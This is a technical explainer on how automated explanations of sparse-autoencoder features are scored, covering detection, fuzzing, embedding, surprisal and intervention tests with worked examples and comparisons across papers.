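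Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a similar example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the three pets. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" has perfect precision, so neither measure is enough alone. Balanced accuracy would give "pet" 1, "dog" 0.83 and "animal" 0.5. But "animal" scores low only because the other three pictures also show animals. If they showed cars, "animal" would score 1 too.

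Overly broad explanations occur in practice. The forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a manual check of the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE, in which 38% of delphi's explanations failed in describable ways, some by being too broad. EleutherAI found related evidence when it had a language model write ten sentences to fit each of 300 explanations for GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences didn't activate the feature. Broad explanations could explain this, since a model told only that a feature fires on "stop" might well write about buses. EleutherAI noted that the problem could also lie with the model that wrote the sentences.

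### Detection

In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and a few short texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. It is not shown which token is supposed to be responsible.

Paulo and colleagues shuffle each feature's 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples and show the scorer five at a time, so scoring one explanation takes 40 prompts. Each of the five has the same chance of being an activating example, whatever the other four are, so the scorer can't work out an answer by elimination, as it could if every prompt contained, say, exactly two activating examples.

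The prompt describes the scorer as a linguistics researcher, gives it the explanation as a "feature of text", and tells it to return only a list with a 1 or a 0 for each example. Sample prompts with their answers show the format. In one, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and the correct list is [1,0,0,0,1]. The first text mentions a tight end. The other labels are slightly inconsistent, because the last text, which mentions a tackle and a guard, gets a 1, while a text about a "defensive end", also a football position, gets a 0. The remaining two texts have nothing to do with football. The instructions also tell the scorer to return 0 if the tokens are mislabelled, which makes sense only for fuzzing.

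Suppose a scorer accepts 76 of the 100 activating examples, with 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coming from the ten deciles in order from strongest to weakest. It also wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 non-activating examples. Balanced accuracy is (0.76 + 0.90)/2 = 0.83. Plain accuracy is also 166/200 = 0.83, because the two groups are the same size.

The current package logs the F1 score along with the counts of right and wrong answers, according to EleutherAI's documentation. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of errors. Here it is 152/(152 + 10 + 24) = 0.82.

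Neither figure gives the precision in ordinary text. If the feature is active in one example in 1,000, then 100,000 random examples contain 100 activating ones, of which the scorer accepts 76. It also accepts 9,990 of the other 99,900, or a tenth, so fewer than 1% of the examples it accepts would activate the feature. Some of those false acceptances would be the scorer's own mistakes, but an explanation with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 could still be far too broad.

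### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is named after a software testing technique that feeds a program faulty input to find weaknesses. The scorer again receives an explanation and five short texts, but some tokens in each text are now marked with double angle brackets, as in the explainer's prompt. The scorer must judge whether each text is marked correctly, meaning that every marked token fits the explanation. The prompt includes a note that all, some or none of the five may be correct.

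The fuzzing sample uses the same explanation about football positions. One text has "about" and "men" in brackets, and the answer is 0 although the text is about offensive line coaches. Another has "defensive" in brackets but also "to the", and the answer is again 0. A text with "running backs" and "end" in brackets gets a 1.

Rightly marked examples come straight from the recorded activations. Wrongly marked ones have to be made up, and here the July 2024 blog post differs from the paper:

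| | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: activating examples | 50, five per decile | 100, ten per decile |
| Detection: non-activating examples | 20 | 100 |
| Fuzzing: rightly marked | 50 activating, five per decile | 100 activating, ten per decile |
| Fuzzing: wrongly marked | 20 activating, two per decile | 100 non-activating |

In the blog's version, EleutherAI took text on which the feature fires and marked tokens on which it doesn't, using the average number of marks per example. For the "stop" feature, a wrongly marked example might contain "don't stop" but have the brackets around a later "the". The text fits the feature, so the scorer has to notice that the marks are in the wrong place.

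In the paper's version, the wrong marks are in text that doesn't activate the feature. This makes the test easier for the scorer, because the text around the marks is usually unrelated to the explanation too. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, uses the same kind of test and describes its wrong marks as random tokens, in the same proportion as in the activating examples. EleutherAI's code now offers both versions, with the paper's as the default and the blog's as an option called "active".

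Matching the number of marks exactly is hard. Chen found that Neuronpedia's copy of the program bases the number of wrong marks on all the active tokens in the activating examples, but in those examples it marks only the tokens that reach 30% of the strongest activation. The wrongly marked examples therefore tend to have more marks, and counting them can be enough to tell the two kinds apart.

Requiring every mark to fit the explanation also makes the test harder for features that fire on many tokens. If a scorer judges each mark correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts 95% of correctly marked examples with one mark, 81% of those with four and 60% of those with ten. An equally good explanation can therefore get a lower fuzzing score just because its feature fires on more tokens per example.

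Both tests normally produce yes-or-no verdicts. They can also use the probability the scorer assigns to its answers, which gives some idea of the scorer's certainty and allows scoring by AUROC instead of balanced accuracy.

### What each test can and cannot see

Detection depends on the kind of text in which a feature fires, so an explanation that describes the right text but identifies the wrong token can still score well. Fuzzing depends much more on the tokens themselves, so an explanation can score well on it while being vague about when those tokens matter. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend running both.

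Feature 2 of layer 8 in the 131k-feature Gemma SAE illustrates the difference between fuzzing and detection. Its explanation describes verbs that connect a subject to further information about it, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The fuzzing score is 0.9 and the detection score is 0.43. The feature typically fires on words like "is", as in "this is technically correct syntax". When brackets surround the "is", the scorer identifies a linking verb and correctly accepts the example. Without the brackets, it rejects the same sentence. It also accepts text on which the feature is inactive, including a sentence saying that preventing larger issues "is better in the long run".

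A detection score of 0.43 is below chance. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half the difference between the acceptance rates for activating and non-activating examples, so the scorer accepted non-activating examples 14 percentage points more often than activating ones. With 200 verdicts, 0.43 is only about two standard errors below 0.5, so the explanation is probably useless for telling the two kinds of example apart, rather than misleading.

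The fuzzing score is high because marks placed at random seldom land on a linking verb. A scorer can therefore get most examples right by checking whether the marked word is one, without knowing which linking verbs activate the feature. Detection shows that the explanation is too broad, because linking verbs occur in almost any passage and the scorer has no good way to tell which passages activate the feature.

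Detection wouldn't expose the same fault in the explanation "the word 'stop'" for the "stop" feature. This explanation is also right about the token and vague about the context, but it would do well on both tests because random text hardly ever contains the word. Detection with random text catches an explanation that is too broad only if the words it describes are common.

An explanation can also score higher on detection than on fuzzing. The explanation for one layer 15 feature, which covers first-, second- and third-person pronouns, scored 0.90 on detection but 0.70 on fuzzing. If the feature sometimes fires on a neighbouring word too, the fuzzing score could be lower partly because every mark must fit the explanation.

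Both tests can miss a token that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature. Quirke and colleagues show a binary feature whose explanation, the verb "search" and its variants, gets perfect scores. One of the feature's activating examples is a list of book titles containing a "Search" on which it doesn't fire. Detection counts the example as activating because the feature fires elsewhere in it. Fuzzing tests only the bracketed tokens, so the inactive "Search" outside the brackets makes no difference. A simulator would have had to predict a value for that token and would have lost some credit for getting it wrong.

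### When the scorer fails to say no

A low score may result from the scorer's errors rather than a bad explanation. In its blog experiments, EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing mostly agreed on activating examples, but that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". The scorer, Llama 3 70B, seems to have tended to accept examples in which the wrong tokens were marked. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard, and found the failure worrying because the wrongly marked tokens were chosen at random. For explanations written from random samples of activating examples, the two scores had no correlation.

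Balanced accuracy reveals when a scorer accepts too many examples, and it shows that the paper's results can't have this problem to the same degree. The median fuzzing score in the paper is 0.76, and even a scorer that accepted every correctly marked example would need to reject 52% of the incorrectly marked ones to reach it. But the paper used a newer scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, and took its incorrectly marked examples from non-activating text. The improvement may therefore come as much from an easier test as from a better scorer, and a fuzzing score from the paper is weaker evidence that an explanation picks out the right tokens within a relevant passage.

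Paulo and colleagues also compared three scorers on the same explanations. The medians were:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Scoring with the 70B model instead of the 8B raises fuzzing scores by 0.06 and detection scores by 0.04, and switching to Claude doesn't raise them further. The same explanation may therefore score 0.70 with a small scorer and 0.76 with a large one. Claude's detection scores are more spread out, with the middle half between 0.58 and 0.87, compared with 0.63 and 0.85 for Llama 70B.

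The figures for the 8B model need some caution. Its medians and quartiles on both tests are identical, to two decimals, to those the paper reports for Llama 8B as an explainer. The paper varied the explainer and the scorer separately, so this would be quite a coincidence, and one set of results may have ended up in both places. The general finding also has support from EleutherAI's earlier blog experiments, where the size of the scorer changed the scores of identical explanations, but scorers of different sizes still tended to agree on which explanations were better. EleutherAI suggested that one could estimate a curve to convert one scorer's results into another's.

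Such a curve would have to account for factors besides model size. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for GPT-2, Chen found an average balanced accuracy of 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B. When Chen ran the same model locally on the rebuilt examples, it scored 0.861. The difference of 0.05 is almost as large as the gap between the 8B and 70B models in the paper.

The wording of an explanation also affects its score, far more in fuzzing than in detection. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rephrased explanations without changing their meaning and had Gemini Flash score each version. They then measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. For detection, the share was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B, another open model. For fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27, so a feature's fuzzing score depended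 largely on which paraphrase the scorer read. They computed fuzzing from verdicts on individual tokens, whereas delphi asks for one verdict per example. Their result is a reason to check delphi's fuzzing scores with paraphrased explanations, but it doesn't directly measure how unstable those scores are.

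## Embedding and surprisal scoring: tests that need no written verdict

In detection and fuzzing, a language model must follow instructions and write a 1 or a 0 for every example. Paulo and colleagues also built two tests in which no model writes anything. Embedding scoring measures how similar each example is to the explanation. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict each example. Both tests give every example a number, and the explanation's score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating example gets a higher number than a random non-activating one.

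### The explanation as a search query

An embedding model maps texts with similar meanings to vectors that point in similar directions. Search systems use such models to find the documents closest to a query. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as the query and the examples as the documents. If the explanation is good, the activating examples should rank first.

The program embeds a set of activating examples and a set of randomly chosen non-activating ones. It then puts the explanation into a fixed instruction, "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the interpretation", and embeds the result. For the query vector *q* and each example vector *d*, it computes the cosine similarity

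$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The AUROC of these similarities is the score.

Suppose the explanation is "Text related to banking and financial institutions", and the test has three activating and three non-activating examples with these invented similarities:

| Example | Activates the feature | Similarity |
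|---|---|---|
| The bank raised its deposit rate | yes | 0.62 |
| Customers queued to withdraw cash | yes | 0.48 |
| The branch will close on Friday | yes | 0.35 |
| The river bank flooded again | no | 0.41 |
| Thank you for your email | no | 0.22 |
| She planted tomatoes in May | no | 0.15 |

Pairing each activating example with each non-activating one gives nine pairs. The first two activating examples have higher similarities than all three non-activating ones, which makes six correct pairs. The sentence about the branch has a higher similarity than the last two non-activating examples but a lower one than the river bank sentence, which adds two more correct pairs. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

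Only the order of the similarities affects the AUROC, so the test needs no cutoff for what counts as a match. The score is still comparable with a detection score, because the AUROC of a test that gives only yes-or-no verdicts equals its balanced accuracy when ties count half. For explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, the median embedding score of 0.68 can therefore be compared directly with the higher detection median of 0.74, even though only the embedding model can express degrees of similarity.

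Paulo and colleagues used Stella-400M, an embedding model with 400 million parameters that does well for its size on a standard benchmark. A model with 7 billion parameters didn't give significantly better scores, although they think the approach hasn't been studied enough. The small model makes this the fastest of their tests, so it can cover many more examples from across a feature's activation range.

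Embedding scoring also saves work when someone compares several explanations of one feature. The example vectors don't depend on the explanation, so the program can store them. With 200 stored examples, testing a new explanation takes one more embedding and 200 similarity calculations, whereas detection would need another 40 prompts to a large language model.

### Whether the explanation makes text easier to predict

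Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The model assigns each token a probability given all the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. If an explanation describes what a feature responds to, placing it before text that activates the feature should lower that text's surprisal.

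For an example *x* and an explanation *z*, Paulo and colleagues define the information value as

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where *z̃* is a stock explanation, "Various unrelated sentences", that stays the same for every feature. A positive value means that the real explanation made the text easier to predict than the stock one did. The score is the AUROC of *V* over the activating and non-activating examples.

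The experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The prompt is a document for the model to continue, with descriptions of text features followed by sentences that match them. The subjects of these descriptions include the Antichrist and related conspiracy theories, four-digit years, banking, and "The" at the start of a sentence. The model processes each test example once with the real explanation and once with the stock one.

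The stock explanation is there because some text is easy to predict whatever comes before it. With invented log probabilities, the six examples above might look like this:

| Example | Activates the feature | log *p* with explanation | log *p* with stock explanation | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank raised its deposit rate | yes | −22 | −27 | 5 |
| Customers queued to withdraw cash | yes | −25 | −29 | 4 |
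| The branch will close on Friday | yes | −21 | −22 | 1 |
| The river bank flooded again | no | −24 | −26 | 2 |
| Thank you for your email | no | −9 | −8 | −1 |
| She planted tomatoes in May | no | −30 | −27 | −3 |

The explanation leads the model to expect "bank", which makes the river text slightly more likely, and it makes the tomato text less likely. Ranking by *V* puts eight of the nine pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.89. Ranking by the first column of log probabilities alone would get only five right, for an AUROC of 0.56, mainly because the stock phrase about an email is more predictable than any other text in the list.

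Surprisal scoring takes much more computation than embedding scoring. The probability of a text depends on the explanation before it, so the 70B model must reread every example for each new explanation, and only the stock results are reusable. The test also needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues note, when discussing simulation, that providers of the leading closed models don't supply these, so in practice surprisal scoring only works with models that users can run themselves.

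### Why both tests follow the topic

Neither test uses the position of the active token. Each example is labeled only as activating or not, so neither score would change if the feature had fired on a different word in each activating example. Detection has this limitation too, but its scorer can look for a particular word when the explanation names one. An embedding model represents all 32 tokens of an example in a single vector. That vector depends much more on the subject of the passage, which affects most of its words, than on a single "and" or "plus".

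Surprisal scoring is more sensitive to single tokens in principle, and Paulo and colleagues describe it as measuring both the relevance of the context and the specificity of the tokens. But a text's log probability is a sum over its tokens, and the active token contributes just one term. Suppose an explanation about conjunctions triples the probability of "plus" in one place, which adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to *V*. If the explanation also randomly shifts the log probability of each of the other 31 tokens up or down by about 0.2, the sum of those shifts is typically about 0.2 × √31, which is also about 1.1. If the non-activating examples have the same random error, and the errors are normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.76.

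An explanation about banking might instead make eight words in the passage 50% more likely each. That adds 8 × ln 1.5, or 3.2, to the passage's log-probability, and under the same assumptions the AUROC would be about 0.98. Making a single unlikely word much more likely can have nearly as large an effect. If the explanation raises the probability of "stop" from 0.02 to 0.4, it adds ln 20, or 3.0. Surprisal scoring should therefore work reasonably well for explanations that name a distinctive word, but poorly for those about common words or grammar.

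Feature 8 of layer 24 in the 131k-feature Gemma SAEs shows how far embedding scoring and simulation can diverge. It has a simulation score of 0.73 and an embedding score of 0.43. Its explanation describes logical operators, conjunctions and other signs of added or contrasting information. In a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicts that the feature fires only on "plus". It is also right about "Plus" in a text about potato bread for ANZAC Day and in another about a comic artist's work on Wonder Woman. These texts share a word but are about different subjects, and their embeddings aren't close to that of the explanation.

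The explanation is partly responsible for the low embedding score. All three texts contain "plus", but the explanation describes a large class of expressions in abstract terms and doesn't include the word. A query containing "plus" might have retrieved these texts more successfully. The explanation still scored well in simulation, because a reader who knows to look for words of addition will find "plus".

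Feature 10 of layer 16 has a simulation score of only 0.04 but an embedding score of 0.74. Its explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression. In one passage, the feature fires within "to close down", but the simulator predicts activations on "waited" and a later "to". Because the explanation covers three parts of speech, it gives the simulator little help in choosing among the tokens.

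According to Paulo and colleagues, the embedding model detects that most of the activating sentences mention motion. The passage they quote is a weak example, because the people in it are waiting in silence for a man to speak. But a score of 0.74 is well above chance, so the explanation helps to find the right passages, though it is nearly useless for finding the right tokens within them.

Marking the active tokens in the examples may not be enough to make an embedding model give them more weight. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) marked the tokens for a later method that embeds activating examples in place of explanations, and found that off-the-shelf embedding models performed poorly. They suspected that the models couldn't interpret the marks, and fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter Stella model for the task.

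### Sorting good explanations from bad

Paulo and colleagues recommend tests that need little compute, like embedding scoring, to try out explanations quickly and to roughly separate good explanations from bad ones that need more work. According to their published quartiles, three quarters of the explanations by Llama 3.1 70B have an embedding score of at least 0.57, but so do a quarter of random explanations. The same calculation for the other tests is below. The last two percentages are estimates that assume the scores of random explanations follow a normal distribution.

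| Test | Cutoff that keeps three quarters of real explanations | Random explanations above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.57 | 25% |
| Detection | 0.63 | about 11% |
| Fuzzing | 0.67 | about 4% |

An embedding score can pick out a group of explanations that deserves a closer look, but it isn't enough to accept or reject any one of them. A cutoff of 0.57 would send the adequate explanation of the "plus" feature back for rewriting and accept the explanation that can't locate its feature's tokens. Good explanations are most likely to fall below the cutoff when the feature responds to function words or grammar, and discarding those features would leave a set biased toward topics. Running fuzzing on the explanations below the cutoff would identify some that should be kept.

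Embedding scores can also affect the choice of explainer settings, because they were the only scores that favoured explanations written from just the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues describe these explanations as more concise and specific. A short phrase about a clear subject probably makes a better search query than a sentence written to cover every weak activation.

Surprisal scoring is harder to put to use in its present form. Paulo and colleagues believe the setup could be improved, because its scores agree least with those of the other tests. They left it out when they compared explainer settings, choosing fuzzing, detection and embedding because these are quick to compute and easy to interpret. Surprisal scores agree most closely with embedding scores, so a user can get a similar ordering of explanations from embedding scoring, which uses a model 175 times smaller. Human ratings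 also agree much less with surprisal and embedding scores than with fuzzing, detection or simulation scores.

### Whether people still use them

The delphi package still includes both tests. EleutherAI documents them briefly and provides an example script for each, but its standard command runs detection. Both tests need a separate setup because they run outside vLLM, which delphi uses to run explainers and scorers efficiently on a local machine.

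Recent work with the pipeline mostly uses scores other than embedding and surprisal. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page lists newly computed fuzzing scores. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), which trains small adapters on pairs of vectors and labels, uses delphi for detection. Van der Ben and colleagues compared simulation, detection and fuzzing with purity, a measure of whether a feature's high activations occur only with the concept described. The pipelines that Chen examined in December 2026 use fuzzing, detection or simulation. Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI have continued to work on embeddings, but they use them to compare examples with one another rather than with an explanation.

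## Intervention scoring: testing an explanation against what the feature does

Detection, fuzzing, embedding and surprisal scoring all check an explanation against the text on which a feature fires. Some features are hard to explain from that text but have a simple effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues built intervention scoring for these features. It increases a feature's activation while the subject model generates text, and tests whether the explanation fits the result.

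### Output features

Feature 157 of layer 32 in the 131k-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation. Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text it fires on, and its detection score is 0.6. It tends to fire where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but a scorer has to guess what Gemma is about to write to recognise those places.

They call a feature an output feature if it causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in ordinary language. They give two reasons for explaining such features by their effects.

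One reason to explain a feature by its effect is that this may scale better. To describe what triggers a feature, the explainer has to approximate the subject model's computation up to that point. This may become too difficult as subject models improve, while the effect may stay simple. For example, a feature might fire when a model has made a mistake in a long calculation, and make it write "wait" or "actually". The explainer would have to find the mistake to describe the trigger, but could describe the effect just by noticing those two words.

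The other reason is that intervention scoring provides causal evidence. Someone who wants to steer a model by turning up a feature needs to know how the feature affects the output, but the text that activates the feature shows only what it correlates with.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* showed that even OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations often mispredict where neurons fire, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. When paired with random neurons, the same explanations had no predictive value.

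The paper then tested causal effects by moving neuron activations from one prompt to another. For example, GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2000 is", and the program records the activations of neurons whose explanations mention years. The model then processes "The year after 2023 is" with those recorded activations in place of its own. If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect, so some neurons did carry the information. The test used neurons rather than SAE features, and the paper found no task in which a single neuron was enough to change the answer. But the result shows that a high simulation score does not guarantee a causal role.

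### Writing an explanation from token probabilities

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues sampled 40 passages of 64 tokens in which the feature fires, with equal numbers from each fifth of its activation range. They cut each passage off at the first token on which the feature fires, so it has not been active earlier in the prompt. Ten of these prompts go to the explainer and 30 to the scorer. The pipeline's usual minimum of 200 activations also applies.

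The explainer is Llama 3.1 8B. It sees each prompt along with the tokens whose probability rises most when the program adds the feature at the last position. One of the worked examples in its instructions looks like this:

| Prompt | Largest rises in probability |
|---|---|
| Given 4x is less than 10, | "4" 0.11, "10" 0.04, "40" 0.02, "2" 0.01 |
| For some reason | "one" 0.14, "1" 0.01, "fr" 0.01 |
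| insurance does not cover claims for accounts with | "one" 0.10, "more" 0.02, "10" 0.01 |

The sample explanation is "numbers". These probabilities come from running the model, so they reflect how later layers process the feature, unlike the promoted tokens in EleutherAI's blog experiments, which came from the weights alone.

### Scoring the explanation

The subject model continues each of the 30 scoring prompts twice, generating up to 8 tokens each time. It generates one continuation normally. For the other, the program adds the feature at the last prompt token and at every token after it.

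The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Paulo and colleagues chose because its probabilities are better calibrated than those of a model trained to follow instructions. The pipeline gives it a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", then records the probability it assigns to the explanation as the next phrase. In one of the scorer's worked examples, the passage is "My favorite food is oranges" and the explanation is "fruits and vegetables".

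For an explanation *z*, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\,\Big]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *i* is a continuation written with the feature turned up, and *g* is one written without it. The outer average is over prompts and the inner ones are over possible continuations, which the program estimates from one continuation of each kind.

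Suppose the explanation is "reputation". With three prompts and invented log probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Prompt | Normal continuation | With the feature | log *p*(*z*), normal | log *p*(*z*), with feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm apologised to protect its | customers from further losses | good name in the industry | −8.5 | −5.0 | 3.5 |
| Before the election, the senator | visited several factories | was widely respected | −9.0 | −7.0 | 2.0 |
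| The bad reviews had damaged the hotel's | reputation with tourists | reputation and its image | −4.4 | −4.2 | 0.2 |

The mean difference is 1.9, so *S* = 1.9. Turning the feature up makes the explanation about 6.7 times as likely on average, since *e* to the power 1.9 is 6.7. A score of 0 means the intervention didn't change how well the explanation fits, and there is no fixed maximum. Intervention scores therefore can't be compared with balanced accuracy or AUROC.

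The last prompt contributes least, even though its continuation with the feature turned up fits the explanation best, because its normal continuation was already about reputation. This could happen often with real output features, because every prompt ends where the feature has just fired. The normal continuation therefore already includes the feature's ordinary effect, and *S* measures only what turning the feature up further adds.

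Intervention scoring measures how much a text helps to predict the explanation, the reverse of surprisal scoring, which measures how much an explanation helps to predict a text. A common phrase such as "numbers" doesn't score higher for being common, because it is equally common after the normal continuation and the one generated under intervention, and *S* is the difference between the two.

### Why the strength has to be fixed

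If the program adds a feature at a high enough strength, the model may repeat a single word, and an explanation that names the word will score well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, where one feature promotes "hair". At a moderate strength, the model writes about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess", but at a high strength it writes only "hair hair hair".

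The paper also shows a layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately has no clear effect, but at a high strength the model repeats "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". The explanation "school" would fit that text very well, although the feature hardly affects the output at lower strengths.

Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength. They define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, *p*, and with it, *p*ᵢₙₜ:

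$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{int}}(t \mid x)}\right]$$

The sum is over all tokens *t* in the vocabulary, and σ is 0 if the intervention changes nothing. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "reputation" from 0.02 to 0.40 and lowers all the others in proportion. The divergence is then 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.40) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.60), or 0.42. Raising the probability to 0.90 instead would give a divergence of 2.16.

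Adding the same amount changes the output more for some features than for others, so the program uses binary search to find the right amount for each. It tries an amount, checks whether the divergence is too high or too low, and halves the remaining range until the divergence is within 10% of the target. The search occasionally misses the target because the divergence doesn't always rise steadily with the amount added.

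*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) takes the same precaution, comparing steering methods only at equal KL divergence. But the control is incomplete in intervention scoring, because σ measures the effect on only the first token after the prompt, while the feature stays turned up for all eight tokens. Two features with equal effects on the first token may have quite different effects by the eighth.

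### What the scores showed

A high score would mean little if arbitrary directions in the model's activations could also produce one. Paulo and colleagues tested this with an untrained SAE made of 131,072 random directions, with 50 active at a time. As another baseline, they shuffled the explanations among the trained features of the same layer. Trained features with their own explanations scored higher than both baselines, and their advantage over the random directions grew with the strength of the intervention.

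Scores were low in early layers and rose in later ones, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to the later layers being closer to the output. The random directions scored poorly even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough by itself to produce a high score.

Arad and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler measure, and they credit Paulo's team with the idea of output features. They amplified a feature after the prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the tokens it promotes became. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, these output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers and rose in the last third. A separate score measured how well the promoted tokens match the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Few features scored high on both.

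Paulo and colleagues expected that some features score poorly on fuzzing because their effects are easier to explain than their triggers. At layer 32, they found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. The fuzzing scores are for explanations written from activating examples, and the intervention scores are for separate explanations written from token probabilities. The correlation therefore compares how well a feature's triggers can be explained with how well its effects can.

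The correlation is too weak to predict a feature's intervention score from its fuzzing score, or to estimate what share of failed explanations belong to output features. It also varies by layer. There was little correlation in early layers, where all intervention scores are small, or in layer 41, and the paper has no clear explanation for the layer 41 result. A poor explainer can also cause a low fuzzing score, whatever the feature does. Individual features are better evidence than the trend that a low fuzzing score isn't a good reason to call a feature meaningless. Many features that would count as unexplained based on their fuzzing scores have effects that a short phrase describes well.

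### Later explanations of effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares explanations written from activating examples with two kinds written from the feature's effects. VocabProj scores tokens from the weights, as EleutherAI's blog experiments did, and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

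Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test is a multiple-choice question. The subject model writes 12 short texts with the feature turned up, and 12 more for each of two random features, with KL divergence held fixed. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the explanation and picks the set that matches, so guessing is right a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with explanations from activating examples, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. The test is fairly lenient, since an explanation only has to fit the feature's texts better than those of two random features, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it noisy.

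Explanations from activating examples were usually better at describing which inputs make the feature fire. Combining all three kinds of evidence described both inputs and effects better than any one kind alone. One feature, for example, fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would convey alone. In a manual check of 100 features, the descriptions of inputs and effects were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the effect was a more general version of the input, or the two descriptions complemented each other.

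Explanations of a feature's effects can also help when the feature never fires on the recorded text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the tokens they promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features, but only 9% of those in SAEs trained on MLP layers. Most of the successes came from a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so they show that the features can fire but give less evidence of when they fire in ordinary text.

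Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, evaluate features without using text or an explainer. They use the weights to find the ten tokens each feature promotes most, then check whether the list is coherent based on the tokens' spelling, their similarity inside the model, and how strongly the feature concentrates on a few of them. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are coherent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

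These shares depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set all three at the median values for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The spelling criterion also favours lists of similarly spelled words, such as "trust", "Trust" and "trusted", so a feature that promotes "reputation", "image" and "standing" could fail it despite having an obvious theme.

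To check that coherent lists of promoted tokens reflect real effects, the researchers removed features while the model was running. In at least 88% of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without one. They also found features that mainly direct attention, the mechanism by which the model moves information between tokens. Removing one of these strongly affects which tokens the next layer attends to, and a list of promoted tokens may not show this effect.

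The most thorough recent method is DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), from *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent writes three explanations: what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It then tests and revises them for up to ten rounds.

DAFI's output score is the share of the total rise in token scores that the explanation covers, minus a penalty for any suppressed tokens it covers. Suppose turning a feature up raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "the" by 3, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The explanation "affectionate words" covers 7 of the 10 points of increase, so it scores 0.7. "Adjectives" covers the same 7 points but also covers "fierce", so it scores 0.5. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because an earlier version of the score rewarded explanations broad enough to cover every candidate token. Detection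 has the same weakness when its non-activating examples are too easy.

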